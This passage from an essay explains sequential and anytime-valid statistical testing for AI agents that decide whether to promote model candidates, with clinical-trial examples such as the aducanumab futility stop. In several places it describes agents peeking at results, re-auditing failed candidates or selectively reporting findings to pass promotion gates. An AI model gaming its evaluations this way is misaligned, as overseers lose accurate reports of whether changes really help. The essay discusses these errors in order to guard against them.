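These thresholds presuppose five equal batches, and schedules slip. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets found a way to allow for this. The plan fixes a *spending function*, $\alpha(t)$, which gives the total false positive risk that the experiment may have used by the time it has collected a fraction $t$ of its planned data. The function starts at 0 and reaches the full 5% at $t = 1$. At each look, a program works out how much risk has become available since the last one and sets the threshold so that the chance of a first crossing at this look equals that amount. One common choice behaves much like the O'Brien–Fleming rule:

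$$\alpha(t) = 2\left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{t}}\right)\right]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The function releases 0.001% by the end of the first batch, 0.19% by the second, 1.1% by the third and 2.8% by the fourth. If the marking program crashes and the second look has to wait until 500 conversations per model, $t$ is 0.5, the function has released 0.56%, and the threshold is 2.54, or a lead of about 6.1 points. The threshold at 400 conversations would have been 2.89. Nobody has to know in advance how many looks there will be.

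The method has two conditions that matter for agents. The timing of a look must not depend on the results, because an agent that looks again soon whenever the lead is just short of the threshold gives itself extra chances at the most favourable moments. And $t$ is a fraction of a planned maximum, so there has to be one. Once the audit has reached 1,000 conversations and spent its 5%, no threshold for a sixth batch can keep the promise. (Tests that need neither a schedule nor a maximum exist, at some cost in power.)

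### Stopping for futility

If the agent can stop early only for success, it spends nearly the full five batches on every useless candidate. If most of its ideas fail, most of the possible saving comes from giving up sooner. Even the crude futility rule in the last row of the table cuts the average audit of a useless candidate from nearly five batches to 3.2, but it also lowers the chance of promoting a good one by about a percentage point.

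Finer rules usually rest on *conditional power*, the probability that the final result will be significant, given the data so far and an assumed effect for the rest. Leaving aside the chance of crossing a threshold before the end, it is

$$\text{CP}(\theta) = \Phi\left(\frac{Z_k\sqrt{t} + \theta(1-t) - c}{\sqrt{1-t}}\right)$$

where $c$ is the final threshold and $\theta$ is the value that the test statistic would reach on average by the end if the assumed effect held throughout. For a 5-point effect in the audit, $\theta$ is 2.95.

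Conditional power depends heavily on what the agent assumes about the remaining data. Say another candidate leads by 1 point after 600 conversations, with 117 harmful answers against 123. If the agent assumes that the true effect in the last two batches will be the hoped-for 5 points, conditional power is 35%. If it assumes that the true effect is the current 1-point lead, conditional power is 3%. Gallo and Roychoudhury (2023), in *Challenges in Implementing Futility Schemes, with Reference to Aducanumab*, warn against treating either figure as the chance of success, since nobody knows the true effect. A *predictive probability* averages over possible effects, weighted by how well each fits the interim data. With no other prior information, it is 7% here.

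Interim estimates are also much less precise than they look. Gallo and Roychoudhury describe a trial designed with 90% power to detect an effect of 10 units. If the estimate halfway through is 5, the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.5 to 13.5, so the data are still compatible with both no effect and the full 10 units. They advise stopping for futility only when results are clearly poor. An experiment with doubtful results can also continue to one more interim look instead of running to the end.

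A futility rule is *binding* if the experiment must stop whenever the result falls below the limit, and *non-binding* if whoever is in charge may continue. Futility stops end some runs that would later have crossed the success threshold by luck, so they lower the audit's false positive rate from 5% to about 4.8%. A design with a binding rule lowers the success thresholds slightly, which brings the rate back up to 5%. If the agent then continues past the futility limit, the false positive rate exceeds 5%. A non-binding rule leaves the success thresholds unchanged, so the agent can continue without pushing the rate above 5%. Because a binding rule would lower the thresholds so little, the audit has no good reason to use one.

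### The aducanumab decision

The best-documented failure of a futility rule concerns aducanumab, Biogen's antibody for Alzheimer's disease. Two almost identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, began in 2015 with 3,285 patients in total. Each compared two dose regimens with a placebo and measured decline after 78 weeks on a clinical rating scale. The plan called for a futility analysis once about half the patients had reached 78 weeks. Statisticians would compute conditional power separately for each trial, but they would use pooled data from both trials to set the assumed effect for the remaining data. A trial could count as futile if its conditional power was below 20%.

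In data up to December 2018, patients on the high dose had declined 18% less than those on placebo in EMERGE, but 15% more in ENGAGE. The pooled effect was therefore close to zero, and conditional power was 12% for EMERGE and 0% for ENGAGE. The trials' independent monitoring committee recommended stopping, and Biogen announced in March 2019 that it was ending both.

Biogen then analysed the data received up to the announcement. The advantage in EMERGE had grown to 22%, and the disadvantage in ENGAGE had shrunk to 2%. Six months after the stop, according to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease*, the company announced that the prediction had been wrong and that the high dose in EMERGE had met its main goal. Average scores in that trial had worsened by 1.35 points with the drug and 1.74 with placebo, on a scale that runs to 18. At the FDA's request, Biogen also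 recalculated conditional power using each trial's own estimate. It stayed at 0% for ENGAGE but rose from 12% to 59% for EMERGE.

The rule assumed that the drug would have about the same effect in both trials and that later patients would respond like earlier ones. The interim results already cast doubt on the first assumption. The second was questionable because protocol changes had let more patients reach the highest dose, and these changes affected more patients in EMERGE than in ENGAGE.

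Pooling was a reasonable choice in theory. Gallo and Roychoudhury calculated how often a 20% limit, applied halfway, would wrongly flag a trial whose treatment works as well as hoped. A single trial judged by its own estimate is wrongly flagged 9.2% of the time. Pooling two trials with the same true effect halves this to 4.6%. But if the treatment works in one trial and has no effect in the other, pooling raises the risk for the successful trial to 17%. An agent would have the same problem if it tested a fine-tune on a small model and a large one, then used the average lead to decide whether to abandon both.

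People still disagree about what the episode proves. The FDA told Biogen in June 2019 that it would have been better not to declare futility. Gallo and Roychoudhury decline to judge the committee, which had information they lack. They defend futility analyses against critics who want to stop using them in Alzheimer's research.

The drug divided the FDA. According to Pink Sheet's *Biogen’s Aducanumab*, the agency's briefing document presented EMERGE as persuasive despite ENGAGE, while its statistical reviewers dissented and called for a new trial. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* reports that Tristan Massie, an FDA biostatistician, thought the EMERGE data did not hold up to scrutiny. The consumer group Public Citizen objected in its *Letter to the FDA Regarding the Review of Biogen’s BLA for Aducanumab* (2020) that no objective reading of the trials supported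 the agency's enthusiasm. Ten of the 11 outside advisers voted against the drug and one abstained, but the FDA approved it in June 2021. *Conventional Versus New Treatment* reports that the European and Japanese authorities rejected it that December.

In this case, a futility rule put EMERGE's chance of success at 12% when the trial was on course to succeed by its own criterion. This does not show that the rule stopped an effective drug, and ending the trials early made it harder to tell whether the drug had a real benefit.

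### What regulators ask of adaptive trials

Regulators call a trial *adaptive* if its plan allows changes based on interim data. The most recent international text is *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) from ICH, the council where drug regulators and the industry agree on common standards. ICH members endorsed the draft for consultation in June 2025, and the US version, FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), is labeled "Not for implementation". The ICH assembly met again in June 2026, but Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026) lists only one final guideline from that meeting, an annex on good clinical practice. The next assembly was due in mid-November. Until ICH adopts a final text, existing regional guidance stays valid. In the United States, that is the guidance described in Mezher's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Adaptive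 Trial Designs* (2019).

The draft prescribes no particular thresholds. For trials meant to confirm that a treatment works, it asks the sponsor to do the following:

- Before the trial starts, specify the number and timing of interim analyses, the rule for each decision and the method of analysis, and justify adapting at all.
- Control the type I error with methods that allow for the adaptations. Changing the sample size in response to the interim effect can more than double the error rate if the analysis ignores the change.
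- Check estimates of the effect for bias, and use adjusted estimates where they exist.
- Stop early for success only with highly persuasive results and enough data on safety and secondary outcomes.
- Prefer non-binding futility rules, because such decisions usually draw on more than the main outcome.
- Where the design's error rates depend on simulation, run enough of it, perhaps 100,000 simulated trials or more per scenario for the type I error.

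*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports complaints from drug companies and European industry groups that they would have to work harder to justify an adaptive design than a conventional one.

### Which requirements suit an agent

Planning in advance is easier for an agent than for a drug company. One standard plan can cover every candidate, which removes most of the burden that the industry complains about, and simulating 100,000 audits of five batches takes very little computation. But an agent can also write a new plan in seconds. If a candidate fails its audit and the agent audits it again from scratch, with another 5% chance of a false promotion, the total chance rises to almost 10%. The plan therefore has to specify how many audits a candidate may have. Even then, the 5% applies to each candidate separately, so an agent that audits 100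 useless candidates will promote about five.

Interim looks are harder to justify when data can be collected quickly. ICH notes that adaptive designs may not suit trials that enrol patients quickly relative to the time needed to measure the outcome, since most patients have joined before the first results come in. Similarly, an agent with enough computers can hold all 1,000 conversations at once. Splitting them into five batches would save computing costs but delay the decision. Interim looks make more sense when each measurement is expensive, for example because people mark the answers or every data point requires training another model.

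The requirement for a minimum amount of data applies fully here too. The audit in the example stopped after 600 conversations. If the new model had a serious fault that appeared in one conversation in 300, the audit would have a 13% chance of missing it, compared with 4% over the full 1,000. The agent can promote the new model early based on the main outcome and still complete the remaining batches to look for such faults.

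An open-ended run conflicts more directly with group-sequential methods, because they need a maximum sample size. The simplest remedy is to limit each candidate's audit, even if the search as a whole has no limit. The agent may then propose candidates for as long as its budget lasts, but each candidate gets at most five batches.

Changing the method midway causes the most serious difficulty. ICH leaves unplanned changes outside the scope of its draft. For planned ones, such as a larger sample, it recommends tests that combine the stages with weights fixed beforehand. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ come from separate data before and after the change, the combined statistic is

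$$z = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2, \qquad w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 1$$

When there is no effect, $z_2$ is standard normal whatever the agent decided after seeing $z_1$, so the weighted combination is also standard normal and the error rate stays at 5%. This holds even if the agent rewrites its training data between the stages, but then a significant result means only that at least one version of the model beat the incumbent. Suppose the model trained on the original data reaches $z_1 = 2.24$ and the model trained on the rewritten data reaches only $z_2 = 0.4$. With equal weights the combined statistic is 1.87, which passes a single final test at 1.645, and the agent would promote the second model even though it had shown almost no advantage over the incumbent.

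ICH's distinction between exploratory and confirmatory trials offers a way around this problem. Exploratory trials may adapt more often, and their protocols may state general principles instead of exact rules, because separate trials will usually check the findings. An agent could likewise revise its method any number of times during the search, then freeze one version and audit it on new conversations under a fixed plan. If it edits the frozen version after the second batch, the edited model is a new candidate and starts again at batch one.

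## Tests that stay valid whenever the agent stops

A group-sequential plan needs a maximum sample size, and the timing of its looks at the data must not depend on the results. An unsupervised agent can easily break both conditions. It may check the score after every test item, stop because its session is about to end, or come back the next day and add more data. Lindon of Netflix argued in the magazine ERCIM News in 2026 that agents unintentionally repeat the old faults of peeking, chasing borderline results and reporting only selected findings. Lindon recommends *anytime-valid* testing, whose error guarantee holds whenever the experiment stops and for whatever reason.

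### Evidence as money won in a bet

Suppose the incumbent and the candidate answer the same test items. An item is decisive if exactly one of the two models gets it right. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets half of their current money on the candidate at every decisive item, at even odds. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. If the models are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and the gambler can't expect a profit. If the money grows twentyfold anyway, there is reason to doubt that the models are equally good.

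The gambler's money is an *e-value*. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, define this as a measure of evidence that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 when there is no effect. An *e-process* is a running e-value that keeps this property at whatever moment the experiment stops:

$$E_t \ge 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[E_\tau] \le 1 \text{ for every stopping rule } \tau$$

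In 1939 Jean Ville proved the inequality that turns such a process into a test. When there is no effect,

$$P(E_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any time } t) \le \alpha$$

With α at 5%, the threshold is 20. To see why the inequality holds, suppose there are 1,000 useless candidates, each starting with 1 unit of money. The agent promotes a candidate as soon as its money reaches 20 units and can drop the others at any time. No stopping rule can make a fair game profitable, so the expected total at the end is at most 1,000 units. Each promoted candidate has at least 20 units and none has less than zero, so the agent promotes at most 50 of the 1,000 on average.

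If an agent keeps checking an ordinary test as data comes in, it will eventually get a positive result even for a useless candidate, but waiting does not guarantee one in this betting test. A win and a loss together multiply the money by 0.75, so on a useless candidate, where wins and losses are about equally common, the money shrinks towards zero.

An agent may combine the e-values of successive experiments by multiplying them, if each is valid given everything that came before. It may also average e-values, even ones calculated from the same data, if it fixes the weights in advance.

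### Confidence sequences

A promotion rule gives only a yes or no, but an agent usually also needs a range for the size of the gain. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size. With 95% probability, all of them contain the true value. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) traces the idea to Herbert Robbins and colleagues, who built on Abraham Wald's sequential tests of the 1940s.

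The construction runs a separate bet against every possible value $\theta$, at odds that would be fair if that value were the true one. The interval contains the values whose bets have not yet succeeded:

$$C_t = \{\theta : E_t^{\theta} < 1/\alpha\}$$

The true value drops out only if a fair game reaches 20, which happens at most 5% of the time.

In the first example, the incumbent scored 60% and the candidate 66% on 200 items. If they disagree on 48 items, the candidate wins 30 and loses 18, a 62.5% share of wins. An ordinary 95% interval for the candidate's long-run share runs from 48% to 75%. A 95% confidence sequence that weights all possible shares equally gives 40% to 81%. This interval is about 50% wider because it has to hold every time the agent might check the results.

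### PACE, step by step

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, made the half-stake bet into a gate for agents that rewrite their own instructions. For each candidate, the money starts again at 1 and the gate works as follows:

1. The incumbent and the candidate answer the same item.
2. If both are right or both are wrong, the gate ignores the item.
3. If only the candidate is right, the money grows by a factor of 1.5. If only the incumbent is right, it shrinks by half.
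4. The agent promotes the candidate as soon as the money reaches 20. If the items run out first, the incumbent stays.

Eight wins without a loss are enough to pass 20, since $1.5^8$ is 25.6 (seven give only 17.1). Ten wins and one loss also suffice, giving 28.8, as do eleven wins and two losses, giving 21.6. The money overshoots 20 a little when it crosses, so the true error rate with unlimited items is between 3.3% and 5%.

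The stake of one half suits large improvements. If the candidate wins a share $p$ of the decisive items, the logarithm of the money changes on average by

$$p \ln 1.5 + (1-p)\ln 0.5$$

per item, which is positive only if $p$ exceeds $\ln 2 / \ln 3$, or about 63%. Below that, the money tends to shrink even though the candidate is better. The 30-to-18 result falls just short, and leaves the gambler with 0.73 units. A single paired test planned for those 200 items would have put the same result right around the 5% limit.

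A smaller stake copes better with small improvements. The best one for a known $p$ is $2p-1$.

| Candidate's share of decisive items | Decisive items for a typical run to reach 20, stake of one half | The same with the best stake |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | money tends to shrink | 600 |
| 60% | money tends to shrink | 150 |
| 65% | 140 | 66 |
| 70% | 39 | 36 |
| 80% | 16 | 16 |

An agent doesn't know $p$ beforehand, but it can split its money among several stakes and use the total, since the average of e-values is an e-value.

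### Greedy promotion against PACE

ZayxShawn compared PACE with the usual greedy rule, which keeps any change that raises the score. The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Their weights stayed fixed while another language model proposed edits to their instructions. Both rules used the same 40 school mathematics problems in every round. ZayxShawn then audited each promoted edit on 120 separate problems. A promotion counted as false if accuracy on the audit set did not rise, and as harmful if it fell.

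In the first experiment, run with five random seeds, the starting instructions contained one deliberately harmful line, so that removing it would bring a large real gain. In the second, run with three seeds, no such gain was available, and the models answered with some randomness.

| Experiment | Model size | Rule | Promotions per run | False | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful line planted | 1.5B | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | +57 points |
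| | | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +57 |
| | 3B | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | +54 |
| | | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +74 |
| No planted gain | 0.5B | Greedy | 20.7 | 82% | −5 |
| | | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | 0 |
| | 1.5B | Greedy | 15.3 | 72% | −3 |
| | | PACE | 0.3 | 33% | −1 |
| | 3B | Greedy | 13.3 | 100% | 0 |
| | | PACE | 0 | none | 0 |

With the planted line, 33% of greedy promotions were harmful at 1.5 billion parameters and 10% at 3 billion. PACE made no harmful promotions and needed about 18% fewer evaluations, because it stopped once a comparison was clear. The 33% false rates for PACE come from about one promotion in three runs, so they mean very little. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the 20-point advantage at 3 billion is within the variation between seeds.

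The greedy rule clearly did badly, though "false" here includes edits that changed nothing, and an audit on 120 problems will mislabel some small gains. There is less evidence that betting in particular helped, because a paired test with a fixed sample size did just as well as PACE with the planted line. Most of the benefit apparently came from simply requiring strong evidence.

The gains in this experiment were also very large. To pass, a candidate needs at least eight more wins than losses, or a 20-point lead on 40 problems. When ZayxShawn planted a milder line, worth about 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them on average, while the greedy rule captured all 18 but with 17% false promotions. An alignment agent looking for gains of 3 or 6 points would find almost none of them with 40 items.

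PACE limits the error for each candidate, not for the whole run. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) instead gives each successive edit a smaller share of one fixed error budget.

### Adding up different experiments

PACE repeats one kind of measurement, but an agent investigating a hypothesis may want to test it in several different ways and decide after each result whether to go on. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER for this. One agent thinks of something that should be observable if the hypothesis is true and designs a test of it. A checker rejects tests with little bearing on the hypothesis. A second agent writes the analysis code and returns a p-value $p_i$, which the system converts into an e-value:

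$$e_i = \kappa\, p_i^{\kappa - 1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1$$

When there is no effect, a valid p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, so the e-value $e_i$ averages exactly 1. The system multiplies the e-values and accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches $1/\alpha$. Huang and colleagues set α at 10%, so the threshold was 10.

One of their examples tests the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of the immune signal interleukin-2. Its figures fit $\kappa = 0.5$, which makes the e-value $0.5/\sqrt{p}$. The first test found nothing ($p = 1$) and halved the accumulated e-value from 1 to 0.5. The second gave $p = 0.0088$ and raised it to 2.67. The third produced no result, and the later total implies that the system counted it as $p = 1$. The fourth gave $p = 0.00047$, which raised the total to 30.8 and ended the investigation. Because the conversion from p-values to e-values is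 conservative, a single test would need a p-value of 0.0025 to reach the threshold of 10.

To measure how often POPPER accepts false hypotheses, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of real datasets so that no true relationships remained. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, POPPER accepted 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% of the false hypotheses on three benchmarks, and 64%, 58% and 59% of the true ones. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values that doesn't account for optional stopping, accepted 17% to 31% of the false hypotheses.

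The formula could not make up for badly designed tests. Without the relevance checker, the error rate on the two gene benchmarks rose to 34% and 30%. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku as the agent, it reached 78% on one of them. In an analysis of failures, the most common cause was the agent misreading a p-value (36%), and in another 17% the test did not follow from the hypothesis. The shuffled data are also an easy check, since shuffling removes the misleading correlations in real data along with the true ones. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) points out that POPPER has so far worked only on static databases, although its design allows for new experiments.

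### Audits that hunt for failures

Betting also lets the agent choose the next test item based on earlier results. A safety auditor does this when it finds a weakness and then tests it further. The items are then no longer a fair sample of all items, so their average score doesn't measure the model's average performance. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) therefore test two other statements in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

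The first claim is that the model reaches a minimum score in every subgroup of inputs above a certain size, such as 5% of the total. The auditor bets against this claim. Suppose the minimum is 83% correct and the auditor bets on a score of 63%. Each error then multiplies the auditor's money by 0.37/0.17, or about 2.2, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.63/0.83, or about 0.76. Four errors in a row multiply it by more than 20. If every subgroup does reach 83%, no choice of subgroup gives the auditor a favourable bet.

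The second statement is that the auditor's strategy will reach a failing subgroup within a given budget of items. Evidence against it means that the model has passed the audit. Zhou and colleagues proved that no anytime-valid test can do better than chance at showing that a model has passed before the budget runs out, so the only verdict an agent can reach early is that the model fails.

In a test on science questions with simulated weaknesses in chemistry, an auditor given the location of the weakness could prove it with 15 to 25 items. Auditors that adjusted their sampling to the results found the weakness more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan, which frequently passed a faulty model. A second test audited a system that extracts patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its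 worst category. The adaptive auditor concentrated on the weak categories without being told which they were. A pass shows only that the auditor used found nothing, and it supports a claim about the whole model only if that auditor would have found any weakness that existed.

The fair odds are known in each of these bets, but not when an agent tries to predict halfway through a long task whether it will fail. For that case, *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) estimates the odds from a few hundred earlier runs with known outcomes. It sets the threshold for stopping based on how high the evidence of failure rose in the runs that succeeded. To be 95% sure of stopping at most 5% of runs that would have succeeded, the method needs at least 59 successful runs for setting the threshold. It assumes that new runs resemble the old ones, which may not hold if the agent keeps changing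 its methods.

### What counts as one observation

Ville's inequality requires each bet to be fair given everything the agent has already seen. Related test items break this condition. Suppose a benchmark contains ten paraphrases of every question, and the models answer all ten the same way. A candidate that gets one question right by luck wins ten bets in a row, so its money goes to 58 and the gate promotes it on a single piece of evidence.

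Guo (2026), in *Evidence-Gated Research*, simulated this problem with groups of observations that had a correlation of 0.95 within each group. With the same data and betting formula, 72.8% of useless candidates crossed the threshold when the test treated every row as independent evidence, compared with 1.3% when it first combined each group into one observation.

Alignment benchmarks contain many such groups, for example several questions about one passage, several turns of one conversation, or many conversations generated from the same scenario. An agent can average the difference between the two models within each group, which gives a number between −1 and 1, and bet on that number. A benchmark with 200 items from 20 scenarios then gives 20 observations. Grouping loses little information if the items in a group are nearly identical, because the extra items add almost none.

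The bet also becomes unfair if the agent changes the candidate after seeing the evidence. In Guo's simulations, an agent viewed the decision data for 64 useless variants and kept the one that looked best. Reusing that data to decide whether to promote the variant raised the false promotion rate from 0.05% to 3.8%, and testing the variant on fresh data brought the rate back down to 0.06%.

### One training run or many

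Test items are the right unit of observation when the agent is adopting one particular trained model, because it will use those same weights again. For a training method that later agents will extend, the right unit is the training run, since random variation in a single run can affect the results on every item. Testing the resulting model on ten thousand items would measure that model very precisely but still provide only one observation of the method.

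This luck can be larger than the sampling noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with different random seeds, which changed only the starting weights of the trainable part and the order of the data. The variation between runs was about twice the ±3.4 points expected from sampling 1,000 test items.

Stopping after one seed can also reverse a result. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested a self-improvement method based on majority voting, using three seeds and the same 175 problems. With the first seed, the model learned to solve 20 problems and lost the ability to solve 11. It gained 19 and lost 29 with the second seed, and gained 18 and lost 24 with the third. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) withdrew a claim from an earlier draft that had relied on a success rate of 0 out of 14 after one training run. Across five seeds, the rate ranged from 0%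 to 86%.

An anytime-valid test that bets on items doesn't protect against chance conditions that affect each model separately. In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, Yu (2026) simulated promotion gates for an agent that improves robot-control models. Checking an ordinary paired test repeatedly led to false promotions 16.1% of the time, and an e-process reduced that to 0.3%. But the simulation assumed that chance conditions affected both models equally. When they affected each model separately, the e-process promoted useless candidates between 12% and 50% of the time.

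The remedy is to bet on training runs. The agent trains with the old method and the new one on several fresh seeds, and each pair of models gives one win or loss. PACE would need eight straight wins, or 16 training runs. Staking 90% of the money on each pair would bring it to 20 after five straight wins, but one loss would destroy nine tenths of it. No test at the 5% level can promote on fewer than five wins, because four in a row happen by chance 6% of the time. In Anthropic's August system, where each run took half an hour on one GPU, five pairs would have taken 5 GPU-hours. That is too much compute to use on every idea, but reasonable for the few that other agents will build on.

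Some systems use rules that take less compute. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes one that promotes a candidate at once if its lead exceeds two standard deviations of the variation between seeds. If the lead is positive but smaller, the agent trains the candidate again with a second seed and promotes it if that run also beats the incumbent. Assuming normal noise and an accurate score for the incumbent, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent has a 2% chance of passing outright and a 24% chance of passing on the second run. The false promotion rate is therefore about one quarter, compared with one half if any positive lead on the first run were enough. *SERA* (2026) found that the best training settings for coding agents could change with the seed. It recommends using at least three seeds and, even then, being sceptical of gains below 2–3%.

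### The cost compared with planned looks

The safety audit from the group-sequential example, with its hoped-for drop in harmful answers from 20% to 15%, shows the price of complete freedom to stop. An e-process can bet on exactly that drop and check the result after every conversation. If $t$ is the amount of data as a fraction of 1,000 conversations per model, and $Z_t$ is the usual test statistic, the money is approximately

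$$E_t = \exp\left(2.95\sqrt{t}\,Z_t - \frac{2.95^2\,t}{2}\right)$$

| Plan | Maximum conversations per model | Average if the candidate is 5 points safer | Chance of promoting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | 1,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| O'Brien–Fleming, five looks | 1,000 | 700 | 89% |
| Pocock, five looks | 1,000 | 600 | 84% |
| E-process | 1,000 | 570 | 80% |
| E-process, allowed to run longer | 1,380 | 630 | 90% |

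With the same maximum sample size, the e-process misses twice as many good candidates as the single test. To match the single test's power, the agent has to allow for almost 40% more data, though on average it uses less than the single test. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) found the same pattern in another setting, where the maximum sample was larger than the fixed sample but the average was no larger. The larger maximum matters mainly for useless candidates, which the agent may drop at any time without raising the error rate, as under a non-binding futility rule.

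The e-process looks better in the table than it usually would, because the bet assumed the correct effect. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, found that a typical e-process had 44% power where a fixed-sample test had 90%. They estimate that existing anytime-valid methods often need nearly twice the sample to reach the same power. In Yu's results, power depended heavily on the test's design. With a real 8-point improvement and at most 1,200 trials, one anytime-valid test had 61% power and another had 86%.

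Holmes and Walker propose a compromise that lets the agent look at the data as often as it likes but, like a group-sequential plan, needs a maximum sample size fixed in advance. At each look, the agent calculates the conditional power of the planned final test, assuming no effect in the remaining data, and stops for success when this passes a high threshold. The test reached 91% power with a maximum sample only 2% larger than the fixed sample.

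A benchmark with 200 items sets a maximum sample size, so Holmes and Walker's test or a few planned looks will find more real improvements than an e-process. The e-process is worth using despite this disadvantage when the agent can keep generating conversations or training new seeds and nobody can say beforehand how many it will need. Lindon's example is software that Netflix releases to a few devices first. Measurements arrive continuously, and engineers want to withdraw a faulty version as soon as the evidence allows.

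## The Bayesian case that the stopping rule does not matter

With every test described so far, an agent that wants the freedom to stop early must use stricter thresholds or a larger sample. Many Bayesian statisticians think it needs neither. In Bayesian statistics, a probability is a degree of belief. The analyst starts with a *prior*, the probability of each hypothesis before seeing the data, and uses Bayes' theorem to turn it into a *posterior*, the probability of each hypothesis afterwards. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage wrote in 1963 that the irrelevance of stopping rules "restores a simplicity and freedom to experimental design". *The Likelihood Principle* (Berger and Wolpert, 1988) quotes the passage and defends it at length.

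### Twelve items and two p-values

One of Berger and Wolpert's examples has nine successes and three failures. Suppose these are a candidate's wins and losses on decisive items. One agent planned to stop after 12 decisive items. A second planned to stop at the candidate's third loss, which came on the twelfth item.

The p-value depends on which other results the plan allowed. For the first agent, it is the chance of nine or more wins in 12 fair coin tosses, or 7.3%. For the second, it is the chance of nine or more wins before the third loss, or 3.3%. At a 5% gate, only the second agent promotes the candidate, although both have the same 12 results.

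If $\theta$ is the candidate's long-run share of wins, the probability of the result is

$$220\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3 \quad\text{and}\quad 55\,\theta^9(1-\theta)^3$$

under the two plans. Read as a function of $\theta$, this probability is the *likelihood*. The two likelihoods differ only by a factor of 4, which cancels in Bayes' theorem. If both agents start with a flat prior, which makes all shares from 0 to 1 equally probable, both conclude that the candidate is better with a probability of 95.4%.

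### The argument in three steps

1. Data provide evidence about $\theta$ only through the likelihood, so two results with proportional likelihoods are equally strong evidence for the same conclusions. This is the *likelihood principle*.
2. A stopping rule that depends only on the observed data multiplies the likelihood by a constant.
3. Therefore the stopping rule makes no difference to what the data show about $\theta$.

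The second step is simple algebra. Let $f_\theta(x_i)$ be the probability of result $i$, and let $s_j$ be the probability that the agent stops after result $j$, given the results so far. The likelihood after $n$ results is

$$L(\theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_\theta(x_i) \;\times\; s_n\prod_{j=1}^{n-1}(1-s_j)$$

Nothing to the right of the multiplication sign depends on $\theta$.

The first step is the controversial one. A Bayesian gets it directly from Bayes' theorem. In 1962 Allan Birnbaum derived it from two principles that many other statisticians accept. The first is that if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, only the experiment actually run counts as evidence. The second is that a summary that keeps all the information about $\theta$ is as good as the full data. Berger and Wolpert argue that anyone who rejects the likelihood principle must reject one of these principles.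 The philosopher Deborah Mayo disputes Birnbaum's proof and sets out the opposing view in *Who is allowed to cheat?* (2013).

Berger and Wolpert also describe a scientist whose 100 observations give a $z$ of 2. The scientist would have collected 100 more if the result had not been significant, so a statistician applies the two-look threshold of 2.18 and asks for more data. All 200 observations give a $z$ of 2.2, just above the threshold. But the scientist would have collected another 100 if a grant had been renewed, so whether the result is significant now depends on the grant committee's decision.

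Mayo replies that a stopping rule is more than a private intention, because it changes how often the experiment would produce a false finding. This reply works well for an agent whose stopping rule is written in its code. If an agent decides as it goes along, nobody can say what it would have done had the results been different, so Berger and Wolpert's complaint is stronger.

### Sampling until the interval excludes zero

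Peter Armitage made the best-known objection at a 1959 meeting, whose proceedings appeared as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage and colleagues, 1962). He accepted that posterior probabilities do not depend on the stopping rule, but considered this a weakness. If an investigator deliberately samples until the data are far enough from a hypothesis, he said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that".

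With a flat prior on the size of an effect, the 95% posterior interval matches the ordinary confidence interval. An agent that keeps sampling until this interval excludes zero will always succeed, even if the true effect is zero, because $z$ eventually passes any fixed threshold. Berger and Wolpert concede that the experimenter has then led the Bayesian to see an effect, and "has done so honestly".

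Savage answered with an urn that holds either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. A sampler draws one ball at a time and puts it back. Each red ball triples the likelihood ratio in favor of the mostly red urn, and each black ball divides it by three. A sampler who keeps drawing until the ratio exceeds 10 needs three more reds than blacks. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of ever reaching that lead is 1 in 27.

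When many effect sizes are possible, the protection holds only on average over the prior. Savage agreed that if the true effect is very slightly negative, an experimenter who keeps sampling is almost sure to convince a Bayesian that it is positive. The defence was that this Bayesian felt sure from the start that the effect was not close to zero. Berger and Wolpert likewise say that anyone who finds zero plausible should give it some prior probability.

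The choice matters a great deal. Suppose an agent keeps testing a useless candidate until $z$ reaches 2, at 5,100 wins in 10,000 decisive items.

| Prior for the candidate's share of wins | Posterior: candidate better | Posterior: exactly equal |
|---|---|---|
| Any share from 0 to 100%, equally probable | 98% | 0% |
| 50% chance of exactly one half, otherwise any share from 0 to 100% | 8% | 92% |
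| 50% chance of exactly one half, otherwise any share from 45% to 55% | 47% | 52% |

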